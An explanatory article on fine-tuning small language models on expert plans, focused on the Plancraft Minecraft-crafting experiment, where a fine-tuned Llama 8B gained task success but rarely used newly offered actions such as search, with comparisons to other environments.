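# Fine-tuning small language models on expert plans: gains in task success and loss of ability to use newly introduced actions

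## How a small language model is trained on expert plans

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Fine-tuning trains such a model further, usually on a narrow set of examples, to make it better at one kind of work. Developers use it to turn a small general chat model into an agent, which chooses actions step by step in an environment such as a game or a phone and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The examples are often expert plans, which are sequences of actions that solve a task. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024), in *Plancraft*, trained a small model on roughly a thousand such plans and found that it solved far more tasks than before but almost never used actions missing from the plans.

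### From a line of text to an executed action

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it assembles a prompt, takes the model's continuation, checks whether it matches a command, runs the command and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order. The action set is all the actions available to the agent in a given test. A tool call, such as a web search, is one kind of action.

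Plancraft is an environment based on the crafting screen of the video game Minecraft, where players combine materials into new items. Its prompt begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developers write before any task starts. The system prompt describes the screen, which has a three-by-three crafting grid with slots A1 to C3, 36 storage slots called I1 to I36, and an output slot where a finished item appears. It then lists the actions, each with a one-line description and a template to fill in. Two actions, "move" and "smelt", change the inventory. Three more are optional, and the experimenters add or delete their lines from test to test. The "think" action lets the model write itself a note, "search" returns the recipe for a named item, and "impossible" ends the attempt by declaring the task unsolvable.

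Few-shot examples follow the instructions and give the model complete worked tasks to imitate. They don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and they affect the model only while they are in the prompt.

In one of Plancraft's two examples, the task is to make andesite, a kind of stone. The first observation gives the goal and the inventory, which holds one diorite in I18 and one cobblestone in I30. The first action is a search for andesite, and the environment returns a recipe with diorite at B1 and cobblestone at B2. A "think" action restates the recipe. The next action is the first to change the inventory, moving the diorite from I18 to B1. The environment returns a new observation with the diorite at B1 and the cobblestone still in storage. Another action moves the cobblestone to B2. The grid now matches the recipe, so the next observation also lists one andesite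 in the output slot. Moving the andesite to I6 completes the task.

If the model names the same slot as source and target, or a quantity above 64, the environment returns an error message and leaves the inventory unchanged. After a legal but pointless move, it shows the goal and the inventory again without an error, so an agent can keep moving items around until the attempt ends at the limit of 30 steps. By contrast, the software in the MiroMind Team's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a research agent that works with web search and code, corrects many malformed calls before executing them, including calls to tools that do not exist.

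### Where the plans come from

Plancraft's expert is a planning program that Dagan and colleagues wrote by hand. It searches the game's recipes for a route from the inventory to the goal, then writes out each recipe as move and smelt actions. Its plans work but are not always the shortest. For instance, it never smelts several items in one action, and a model trained on its plans will tend to copy this inefficiency.

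People can also serve as experts. In the Video Pretraining project of 2022, Baker and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of Minecraft videos. More often now, the expert is a stronger language model. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) wanted a small model to decide, step by step, which of 21 repair routines to run on a faulty formal description of a planning problem. They first had GPT-5-mini make these decisions and kept only the trajectories whose final plan was accepted by a separate checking program, which left about 200. They expanded these to about 5,000 by paraphrasing and renaming, then used a language model's quality ratings to reduce the set to about 2,000, which gave the small model 12,000 to 15,000 single decisions to learn from. They needed the ratings because the checking program checks only the final plan, so it accepts successful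 trajectories that contain pointless steps.

Developers turn each action in an expert plan into a training example. A planner's solution to the andesite task takes three moves, so it gives three examples, each pairing the history so far (goal, observations, earlier moves) with the expert's next move. The examples leave out the search and the notes from the few-shot version. The planner doesn't need to search because its code contains every recipe, so the lack of searches in its plans is not evidence that searching wouldn't help a model.

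Dagan and colleagues report 1,145 training trajectories, which is also the size of their whole training split. Because 200 of the tasks in that split are deliberately unsolvable, the number of actual solutions is probably closer to 945.

### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make the expert's actions more probable. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after history $h$. For an expert trajectory with actions $a^*_1, \dots, a^*_T$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

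$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid h_t)$$

At each step in the expert's record, the model assigns a probability to the action the expert took next. The training loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. An action with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the expert actions the model rates least probable add the most. An action usually consists of several tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs.

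The history in this formula comes from the expert, and no actions or tools run during training. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the tool outputs come from earlier runs and serve only as input, so the model learns what to do after a search result without having to predict the result. Because the history is the expert's, the model also gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, unless the expert made similar ones.

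Projects differ in what they treat as the expert's output. The MiroMind Team trains on the expert's written reasoning as well as its tool calls. Plancraft's examples contain only actions, and Mangannavar and colleagues reduce the target to one token, the number of the repair routine. In every version, the training loss is summed only over what the expert did. An action that never appears in the plans has no term in the loss, but training can still lower its probability because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one.

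### LoRA, and learning from the model's own attempts

Dagan and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with about eight billion weights. Retraining all of them takes a great deal of memory, so they used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

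$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 64$, the value in Plancraft, that is about 524,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 3 percent. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the untuned model, and subtracting the added part afterwards brings the untuned model back. Whatever a LoRA-tuned agent seems to have forgotten, the original weights are all still there. With the added matrices in place the agent can behave quite differently all the same.

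LoRA is probably an adequate substitute for training every weight at this scale. In the experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. However, those experiments measured performance on the training objective, not the use of unfamiliar actions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require an expert's record, so nobody has to know the right action at each step. The model makes its own attempts, the environment executes them, and a score for the outcome determines whether training makes the actions in an attempt more or less probable. In the version that the MiroMind Team uses, the model tries each task several times and training favors the attempts that beat the group's average. RL provides much less feedback than an expert's record, which carries information in every token. Thinking Machines estimates that RL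 provides on the order of one bit per attempt. RL also can't reward actions that the model never tries.

### Why developers do this with small models

Small models are used largely because they are cheaper. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts most models below ten billion parameters (weights) as small. It estimates that a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours. It also argues that agents need only a few of a model's abilities but must follow one output format strictly, which cheap fine-tuning can teach the model to do.

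Mangannavar and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six hours on a machine with eight data-center GPUs. The trained model made each decision in under ten milliseconds on a single consumer GPU and cost $0.004 per task, compared with roughly $0.18 for prompting GPT-5-mini to do the same job. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems, the system solved 94.9 percent when the small model made the decisions and 91.6 percent when its teacher did.

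Some developers want the agent to run on the user's own device. *TinyLLM* (2025) lists the drawbacks of running it on a remote server, including network delay, the need for a constant connection and the exposure of private data. Memory is becoming less of an obstacle to running agents on devices. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) run a 2.5-billion-parameter agent in 3.0 GiB. Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025) has only 270 million parameters and turns spoken-style requests such as "turn on the flashlight" into phone commands. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on such commands from 58 to 85 percent.

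Google recommends FunctionGemma for applications with a defined set of actions, but action sets can change after training. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, a server can announce that its list of tools has changed, and the program that runs the agent then fetches the new list. Mangannavar and colleagues inherited 13 repair routines and extended them to 21 before training. If they had trained first, the eight added routines would have been new actions, meaning actions that the prompt describes at test time but that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

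### Cannot, does badly, never chooses

When an agent gets no benefit from a new action, such as "search" in Plancraft, it may be unable to perform the action, meaning that no amount of prompting or resampling yields a valid search command. It may perform the action badly, by asking for an item that does not exist or by receiving the right recipe and putting the ingredients in the wrong slots. Or it may be able to write a perfect search command and follow the recipe, but never choose to search because some other command is always more probable. These cases need different fixes, and a success rate alone does not distinguish them. Developers already treat the choice of action as a separate problem. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026), for example, trains the model specifically to choose between similar functions.

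With only "move" and "smelt" available, the untuned Llama 8B in Plancraft produced an average of 6.85 invalid commands per attempt. When Dagan and colleagues also offered "think", with a description and an example of its use, the average fell to 0.20 with no change to the model's weights. The model could evidently write valid commands, but how reliably it did so depended on the prompt.

Repeated sampling gives a better test. Zhao and colleagues measure "sampling lift", the share of problems a model solves in at least one of 16 tries minus the share it solves in a single try. A large lift is a sign that the model has abilities its most likely output doesn't show. They apply the measure to whole problems, but the same reasoning applies to single actions, within limits. If "search" has one chance in 10,000 of appearing at each step, 16 attempts of 30 steps each have only about a 5% chance of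 including it, so the agent will usually look incapable of searching. A more direct test is to write "search" for the model and let it finish the command. If it then names the right item and follows the recipe that comes back, it was able to use the action but wasn't choosing it.

Developers fine-tune a model on plans made of moves and smelts. After training, they add a search action to its prompt, describe and illustrate how to use it, and give the model tasks for which it often lacks the recipe. The question is whether the model searches and, if it doesn't, whether it has lost the ability to or has just become too unlikely to choose that action.

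## What the Plancraft experiment found

In the Plancraft experiment, Dagan and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned model used the new actions. The model solved about ten times as many tasks as it had before fine-tuning. When they gave it a search action that returned correct recipes, it searched about once in every twelve attempts, although it still failed more than half the tasks.

### The crafting tasks

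Plancraft's screen has 46 slots, and each "move" or "smelt" action specifies a source slot, a target slot and a quantity. The agent has to lay out the ingredients itself, because Plancraft lacks the "craft" command that some other Minecraft environments, such as MineDojo and TextCraft, provide for assembling an item from whatever the player holds.

The difficulty of crafting an item depends on its recipe. A smelting recipe takes one action and doesn't use the crafting grid. A shapeless recipe works with the right ingredients anywhere in the grid, while a shaped recipe also needs each ingredient in the right position. Mixed tasks combine different kinds of recipes in sequence. To make a green bed, for example, the agent smelts a cactus into green dye, puts the dye and a white bed in the grid, and moves the finished bed into storage.

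To generate a task, Dagan and colleagues pick a target item and work backwards through its recipes to the materials it requires. They put those materials in the inventory along with 4, 8 or 16 useless items. To make a task unsolvable, they remove a key material. They keep a solvable task only if their planner can complete it within 30 steps. They sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty by the number of items and recipes involved. The full test set includes 128 items that never occur in the training set, so an agent can't solve everything by repeating recipes from its training plans.

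The agent sees the whole inventory at every step, and a valid action always has the same effect. The main thing it lacks is knowledge of the recipes, which "search" provides.

### The planner and the three extra actions

The planner first builds a graph of which items are used to make which others. It then tries a recipe that the inventory allows, updates the inventory and repeats, backtracking when a route fails and storing intermediate results to avoid repeating work. It keeps the shortest sequence of recipes it finds, stops searching after 30 seconds, and translates the recipes into moves and smelts only at the end, so it can miss shorter plans. It returns nothing for an unsolvable task, so its plans contain no examples of an agent giving up. They also contain no examples of an agent looking something up.

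The search action returns every recipe for the named item, with exact slots, whether or not the agent has the ingredients. A search for an iron ingot returns three recipes (break up an iron block, smelt iron ore, or fill the grid with nine nuggets), and the agent has to work out which one it can use. Searching for an item with no recipe returns an error message. Dagan and colleagues also collected pages from the Minecraft Wiki, a reference site written by players, but left them out of these experiments because they wanted to know what agents do with correct information. An ordinary search tool, which may return partial or irrelevant results, would probably help less than the one in Plancraft.

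After a "think" action, the environment replies "Ok" and the note stays in the history. According to Dagan and colleagues' software documentation, an agent can make three notes or searches in a row, and a fourth is treated as an empty step in the game. An "impossible" declaration counts as a success only if the task is unsolvable. The agent has to give a reason, but the reason doesn't affect the score. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), which reuses Plancraft's success check, also leaves the explanation ungraded.

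### The training and the test

Dagan and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Llama 8B, trained only on the planner's moves and smelts, with the untuned Llama 8B, the larger Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Every model received the same prompt for a given action set. The prompt's two worked examples demonstrate "think" and "search" when those actions are available. The prompt also describes "impossible" and gives a template for it, but does not demonstrate it.

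Each model attempted all 117 test tasks five times, at a sampling temperature of 0.6, so its output varied somewhat between runs. Twenty of the tasks were unsolvable, and the success rate covers only the other 97, so one percentage point is about one task. Repeating the runs evens out this variation, but it can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy or hard. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

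For the unsolvable tasks, Dagan and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the agent's "impossible" declarations that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of unsolvable tasks that it declares impossible):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect agent scores 1. An agent that never declares a task impossible scores 0, and one that declares every task impossible on its first step scores about 0.29 on this test set.

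Scores from other work on Plancraft are not always comparable. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the same 117 tasks but includes the unsolvable ones in its overall success rate. An agent that never uses "impossible" would then score at most 83 percent, and about 33 percent if it solved 40 percent of the solvable tasks.

### The gain from fine-tuning

With only "move" and "smelt" available, the untuned Llama 8B solved 4 percent of the solvable tasks and the fine-tuned version solved 40 percent. Invalid commands fell from 6.85 to 0.02 per attempt.

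Most of the gain from fine-tuning must have come from choosing better moves rather than from formatting commands correctly. "Think" had already made nearly all of the untuned model's commands valid, but the model's success rate rose only to 6 percent.

The results by recipe type support this. With two actions available, fine-tuning raised success on shaped recipes from 1 to 41 percent, and on shapeless ones from 20 to 77 percent. The untuned Llama 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights, succeeded on 12 percent of shaped recipes. With "think" added, it solved 26 percent of all solvable tasks, compared with 40 percent for the small fine-tuned model. In this experiment, fine-tuning on a thousand plans, or slightly fewer, improved success more than using a much larger model did, as long as neither model could look up a recipe.

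What the model learned from those plans is less clear. It may have memorized recipes, learned how to arrange ingredients in general, or done some of both. Comparing its success on items that do and don't appear in the training plans would help distinguish these possibilities. The answer also affects how useful searching would be, since a memorized recipe doesn't help with an unfamiliar item.

### The loss

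Adding "search" to the prompt greatly improved the results of the untuned models. Llama 8B went from 6 percent with "think" alone to 22 percent with both, and Llama 70B went from 26 to 67 percent. The fine-tuned model scored 41 percent, one point above its result with no extra actions.

The fine-tuned model hardly used the new search action. Dagan and colleagues counted an average of 0.08 searches per task, which means that at most 8 attempts in 100 included one. Roughly one action in 250 was a search, compared with about one in ten before fine-tuning. The prompt was the same in both cases, and it described the action and showed it in use.

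These counts also suggest that the fine-tuned model could still write a valid search for a real item, at least sometimes, though it did so far less often. It averaged 0.08 searches per attempt, or 40 to 50 over the whole test. With "search" available, it produced only 0.01 invalid commands per attempt, and Plancraft counts a search for an item with no recipe as an error. Even if every invalid command was a failed search, about four in five of its searches must have worked. The counts don't show whether it then followed the recipe correctly.

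The fine-tuned model searched once in twelve attempts and failed 59 percent of the solvable tasks, even though it could look up correct recipes. An agent that searched only when it needed help would have searched far more often. On the tasks it did solve, the model may have learned enough of the planner's recipes that it didn't need to search much.

### What the missing searches may have cost

Dagan and colleagues also report success rates by recipe type. The table below gives the percentages for each model with "think" available, before and after they added "search".

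| Model | Extra actions | Smelting | Shapeless | Shaped | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 8B | think | 18 | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Untuned 8B | think, search | 98 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | think | 65 | 81 | 42 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | think, search | 86 | 77 | 43 | 21 |
| Untuned 70B | think | 69 | 57 | 25 | 12 |
| Untuned 70B | think, search | 100 | 80 | 80 | 42 |

Smelting is the only kind of task where the untuned 8B model beat its fine-tuned version, with a success rate of 98 percent against 86 percent. This makes sense because the search result is nearly the whole solution for these tasks. The agent reads which item to smelt and then smelts it. The fine-tuned model could also search, but rarely did.

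This comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. The overall success rates average the four task types, weighted by the number of tasks in each. The published figures are consistent with about 3 percent of the solvable tasks being pure smelting, roughly 12 percent shapeless, 36 percent mixed and half shaped. With those shares, a 12-point gap on smelting changes the overall rate by less than half a point. The fine-tuned model's smelting score also moved by more than 12 points for no obvious reason. It was 88 percent with two actions, 65 percent with "think" added and 86 percent with "search" added as well, even though the model made little use of either extra action.

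Shaped recipes probably matter more. Searching raised Llama 70B's success rate on them from 25 to 80 percent, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 42 or 43 percent. If the fine-tuned model had matched Llama 70B on shaped recipes alone, its overall success rate would have risen by about 18 points, to nearly 60 percent.

It is uncertain whether an 8B model could get that far. With "search", the untuned 8B model solved only 22 percent of the tasks with shaped recipes, although the search results gave the exact slot for every ingredient. It looked up recipes but often failed to carry them out, whereas the fine-tuned model was good at arranging items but rarely looked up recipes. A model with both skills might have done better than either version, but Dagan and colleagues did not train one, so the effect of the missing searches on the fine-tuned model's success remains an estimate.

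### When a new action makes things worse

Using a newly offered action can lower an agent's success. When Dagan and colleagues added "impossible" to the other four actions, the untuned Llama 8B's success rate on solvable tasks fell from 22 to 12 percent because it gave up on tasks it could have solved. Llama 70B's rate fell by only about two points.

The paper illustrates the problem with four attempts by the untuned 8B model at one task, making light gray glazed terracotta. The inventory already contains light gray terracotta, and smelting it once completes the task.

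With "think" available, one attempt succeeds despite some confused notes about dyes and a pointless move. In another, the model tries to get concrete powder and then water, neither of which it needs, until it runs out of steps. With "search" added, it looks up the recipe, restates it and smelts the terracotta. With "impossible" added too, it searches for and finds the same recipe, then declares the task impossible. It gives the contradictory reason that the inventory contains no light gray terracotta, only a single one in the wrong slot.

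In the first version of the paper, the untuned 8B model declared tasks impossible 0.72 times per attempt on average and had an F1 score of 0.32 for identifying unsolvable tasks. These figures imply that it caught more than four in five of the unsolvable tasks, but that only about one in five of its declarations was correct. An agent that always gives up immediately would score 0.29, barely lower. Llama 70B scored 0.64 and made only 0.16 declarations per attempt.

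A model can correctly declare a task impossible even when its reasoning is muddled. In one of the paper's examples, the 8B model has to make a diorite wall but has no diorite. It looks up the recipe, sees that it needs six pieces and rightly stops. But it also writes that it made some andesite earlier, which it hadn't. Andesite is the item in the prompt's worked example, so the model had apparently confused the example with its own task.

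The fine-tuned model never declared a task impossible, so its F1 score was 0.00. On unsolvable tasks, it kept moving items around until the attempt ended. On solvable tasks, it had the advantage that it could not give up too early. Judged only by success rate, it would appear to handle the new action better than the untuned model did. An agent that can't stop has other drawbacks in practical use, which the success rate on solvable tasks doesn't measure.

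The lack of a demonstration is unlikely to explain the zero. None of the models saw "impossible" in use, and the untuned ones learned to use it from its description, though the small one used it far too often. In a separate run, Dagan and colleagues removed the worked examples from Llama 70B's prompt. It still made 1.63 searches per attempt, down from 2.42 with the examples, and its success rate fell from 65 to 53 percent. A line of description is therefore enough for an untuned model of that size to start using a new action. They report no such run for the 8B model.

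Some later research restricts which agents can give up. *Agents that Matter* (2026) divides Plancraft tasks among several cooperating agents. Every agent can search for recipes, but only one, the validator, can declare a target impossible. This limits the damage from an agent that gives up too soon, but doesn't help with one that keeps going indefinitely.

### The same pattern in the first version

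The paper exists in two versions. Dagan and colleagues released the first in December 2024 and a revision in July 2025, and they changed the rules for ending an attempt. The revision stops each attempt after 30 steps. The first version allowed up to 80, but it also ended an attempt if the agent went ten steps in the game without crafting anything new. These are the first version's success rates, in percent:

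| Actions available | Untuned 8B | Fine-tuned 8B | Untuned 70B | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move, smelt | 4 | 41 | 16 | 11 |
| with think | 6 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| with think, search | 30 | 38 | 53 | 27 |
| with think, search, impossible | 18 | 36 | 55 | 28 |

All three untuned models improved sharply when they could search, but the fine-tuned one did not. It made 0.01 searches per attempt (on the order of one action in a thousand), compared with 3.18 (one in eight) for the same model before fine-tuning. It hardly used "think" either, writing 0.06 notes per attempt when that was the only extra action, while the untuned model wrote 9.50. The fine-tuned model's F1 score for "impossible" was zero here as well.

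With "search" available, Llama 70B's success rate rose from 53 percent in the first version to 67 percent in the second, while the untuned 8B model's fell from 30 to 22 percent. The change in stopping rules may have affected the two models differently because the ten-step rule penalizes slow but sound attempts, while the 30-step limit cuts off long, wandering ones. The untuned 8B model's gain from searching therefore depends somewhat on how the test ends, but the fine-tuned model fails to search under both sets of rules.

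Two smaller claims in the first version are less well supported. Dagan and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuned model's success decreased slightly with each additional action. Their figures go from 41 to 37, then up to 38 and down to 36, a spread of about five tasks, and in the revision the model did no worse with "search" than without any extra actions. They also linked its neglect of the extra actions to its short plans. But plan length includes only moves and smelts, so notes and searches don't lengthen a plan. With all five actions available, the untuned 8B model had shorter plans on average (9.77 against 10.38), presumably because it often gave up. The fine-tuned model was still more efficient on the tasks it solved, where its plans were much closer in length to the planner's.

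### How far the authors' conclusion reaches

On the web page for *An evaluation dataset for planning with LLM agents*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides describe the fine-tuned model's "inability to effectively use new actions" as a key limitation and suggest that fine-tuning "may overly constrain behaviour". The 2025 revision has nearly the same wording, with "agentic behaviour" in place of "behaviour".

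The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning made the model search less. The fine-tuned and untuned models began with identical weights and received the same prompts and tasks, yet the untuned model searched regularly and the fine-tuned one almost never did. The difference is far too large to be chance. However, "almost never chooses to search" would describe the fine-tuned model more accurately than "inability". It did sometimes search, apparently without much trouble, and Dagan and colleagues report no test in which they started a search command for it and let it finish.

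It is harder to say which part of the training caused the loss of ability to use new actions. Plancraft fine-tuned one model in one way, and several features of that training could have contributed. The plans contained only two kinds of action. They had no written reasoning, so the model learned to go straight from an observation to a command. They all came from a single planner with a very regular style. The training may also have gone on longer, or changed the weights more, than the task required.

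Dagan and colleagues did not run the obvious comparison, which is to train a second model in the same way on plans that include some searches and some justified uses of "impossible". If that model still searched when it lacked a recipe, the missing examples would be the likely cause of the problem, and developers could fix it by changing the data. They also did not run a stricter test, in which the plans include searches but leave out "impossible". Whether the model used "impossible" anyway would show if training on one optional action preserves a model's use of others. Nor did they vary the number of plans or the strength of the training.

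It is also unclear whether Dagan and colleagues left out the 200 unsolvable training tasks, though they most likely did. If they included some record of those tasks, it could only have shown an agent moving and smelting when it should have stopped, because the trajectories contain no other actions. That would make the F1 score of zero much less surprising.

The paper does not specify whether the system prompt listed the three extra actions during training. The documentation for the released software describes a script that reruns the evaluations, but it doesn't cover training. If the prompt listed only "move" and "smelt", the model first encountered the other actions in this setting during the test. If it listed all five, the model had seen thousands of steps where a search was available but the expert did something else, which amounts to training it to ignore the search action.

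## Training runs in other environments, and how far their gains carry over

Dagan and colleagues fine-tuned one model in one environment, Plancraft, so the tenfold gain could be specific to crafting. Other researchers have trained small models on expert plans for robots, office websites and industrial equipment, and usually report large gains on tasks that resemble the training data. In environments the models haven't trained on, the gains tend to be small, and some trained models score close to zero.

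### An early comparison in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld, which Dagan and colleagues list among the environments comparable to Plancraft, is an early and rather discouraging case of training on expert plans. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a text simulation of a house and workshop where an agent carries out school science experiments, such as boiling a liquid or finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent has 25 kinds of action, which combine with the objects around it into about 200,000 possible commands per step. Hand-written programs supplied the expert solutions, as in Plancraft.

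Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on 211,092 steps from these solutions. It averaged 0.08 out of 1 on new variations of the 30 tasks, with partial credit for subgoals. A network of only 1.5 million parameters, trained by RL without demonstrations, scored 0.17. The language model's first choice of command was often invalid, so Wang and colleagues executed the highest-ranked command that the simulator would accept. Even with this help, the model scored 0.19 on one of the easiest tasks, finding a non-living thing, while an agent picking valid actions at random scored 0.63.

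These results don't contradict Plancraft's. Wang and colleagues didn't test the language model before training it, so 0.08 may well have been an improvement. The model was also from an older generation, built for answering science questions, and it received only the latest two observations and its last action. Plancraft's agent has the whole history in its prompt, which matters in an experiment that takes dozens of steps.

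### Small models that catch up with their teacher

Newer small models gain far more. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) takes three robot planners that rely on GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and replaces GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 3B, which fits on a robot's own computer. The training method, PRISM, needs no human demonstrations. A language model generates environments and tasks as text, and GPT-4o plans step by step in them, with only part of each environment visible at first and more revealed as it acts. PRISM discards unfinished attempts and trains the small model on GPT-4o's actions in the rest. The table gives success rates in percent.

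| Planner | Tasks | Training examples | Untuned 3B | Trained 3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | mapping and exploring with real robots | 3,200 | 13.5 | 92.0 | 98.1 |
| SayCan | rearranging blocks and bowls | 1,500 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLM-Planner | simulated household chores | 1,000 | 1.8 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Ravichandran and colleagues summarize this as a rise from 10–20 percent of GPT-4o's performance to over 93 percent. On household chores, the trained model still fails about five tasks in six because GPT-4o, its teacher, fails about as many.

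The gains carried over to new places. The model trained only in text environments, then directed a ground robot and a drone through real buildings and outdoor sites. However, PRISM produces a direct replacement for GPT-4o with the same interface, and Ravichandran and colleagues kept the same actions throughout, adding none after training.

PRISM also shows that fine-tuning on expert plans doesn't by itself stop a model from looking things up. GPT-4o's plans contain many actions that only gather information, such as mapping an area or inspecting an object, and the small model learned to use them. In one example, the untuned model assumes that a car is undamaged and answers the user immediately, while the trained model goes to inspect the car. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped hiding parts of the training environments, the trained model completed seven of eleven tasks instead of ten.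 It failed on tasks where the robot had to plan repeatedly as it learned more. Eleven tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result makes it more plausible that Plancraft's model rarely searched because its expert never had anything to find out.

### Training the tool list into the weights

Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, went further and removed the descriptions of the actions from the prompt. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of maintenance questions about industrial equipment, with 23 tools on five servers. The tool descriptions take up about 2,200 of the full prompt's 2,400 tokens. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prepared the training data using the full descriptions. The small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, had to learn the tools' names, arguments and uses from about 1,700 examples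 that omitted the descriptions.

The main score compares the tools a plan names with those in a reference plan, using the same F1 formula as Plancraft's test for impossible tasks. Untuned Gemma scored 0.47 with the tool list in its prompt and zero without it. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.635 without the list, and Qwen scored 0.605. The test had only 30 scenarios and graded the plans without executing them. In a separate pilot that executed plans, seven of ten scenarios succeeded.

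Fine-tuning also taught the models what a reference plan in this benchmark looks like, which the untuned model had to guess. Part of the improvement may come from this rather than from knowing the tools. Testing the fine-tuned model with the tool list restored would help separate the two effects, and Shemla and colleagues suggest this for future work.

Under this design, the model has no tool list to consult, so it cannot detect a newly installed tool. Shemla and colleagues accept that a changed catalog requires more training, and they deliberately test no unseen tools. A developer could instead describe the new tool in the prompt, but the model was trained on prompts without a tool list, so it has had no training in choosing from one. It might ignore the description much as Plancraft's model ignored "search", although nobody has tested this here.

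Retraining on a description alone would probably not be enough either. Gemma learned poorly from about 500 examples that only stated facts about the tools. Another language model, judging its plans, scored them 2.59 out of 5, below the 2.88 for the untuned model with the tool list. After training on about 1,200 example plans, Gemma scored 3.90. The comparison is rough because the two training sets differ in size, but it suggests that a model needs examples of a new tool's use to learn it.

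The models also lost some general ability through the training. On 100 multiple-choice questions unrelated to the tools, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent and Qwen's from 75 to 46 percent.

### When closer imitation makes a worse agent

In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found that training loss is not a reliable sign of such damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in Plancraft, to operate websites. Their main test, WorkArena, consists of office tasks such as filling in forms on a business platform. The experts were two larger language models, and the researchers kept only their successful attempts.

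They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, and tracked how well each model predicted the experts' actions. On new versions of tasks from the training data, the model that predicted those actions worst performed best as an agent. On types of task that were not in the training data, the models ended up predicting the experts' actions about equally well, but one of them lost the ability to do the tasks.

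In one run that Caccia and colleagues examined in detail, the model performed best after 5,120 training examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task, probably by luck. Whenever a task asked it to change the current user, it began by clicking on an element called "a324", which was the sample action in its prompt. It had also almost stopped writing out its reasoning before acting.

They blame the model's lack of practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and say it also forgot some of its earlier reasoning ability. The lack of practice helps explain why the loss is a poor guide to success. The loss averages over many steps from successful attempts, while a live agent can fail because of one bad click at the start. Of the datasets compared, the one containing only attempts with written reasoning worked best, raising success by nearly 15 percent over the untuned model and by almost 5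 percent over the next best dataset.

### From 83 percent to zero in new planning domains

The results so far mostly concern tasks that resemble the training data. Automated planning allows a stricter test, because researchers can replace the whole set of actions. A planning domain is a formal description of a small world, usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It lists the possible actions, when each is allowed, and what each changes. A problem adds some objects, a starting situation and a goal.

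In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains. On 1,000 new problems from the same domains, 82.9 percent of the model's plans were valid, meaning that every action was allowed and the plan reached the goal. None of its plans were valid on 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase. The prompt fully described each domain, so most or all of the actions in Rover and Briefcase were new in the same sense as "search" in Plancraft.

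The failure looks different from Plancraft's, though. In the unseen domains, the model had no familiar actions to fall back on. It usually wrote the new ones correctly, with the right kinds of arguments, and seldom violated their conditions. But it failed to choose actions that would bring it closer to the goal, so its plans looped or wandered.

The gain from fine-tuning didn't carry over to the unseen domains, but the zero also doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability. Belcamino and colleagues don't report how the untuned model did on those domains, and it may not have been able to plan in them either. They do mention that RL wouldn't work directly on the untuned model because it earned rewards too rarely, so it can't have produced many valid plans even in the ten training domains.

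To find out how much the model relied on familiar words, Belcamino and colleagues trained another version in which they gradually replaced all the names of actions, objects and properties with meaningless labels such as "a_0" and "o_7". They chose new labels for every problem. The test problems also used meaningless labels, so the results don't show how a model would perform without training on renamed actions. The new version produced valid plans for 71.4 percent of problems in the trained domains. In Maintenance, success fell from 98 percent to zero, while in Blocksworld, where the agent stacks blocks, it rose from 90 to 100 percent.

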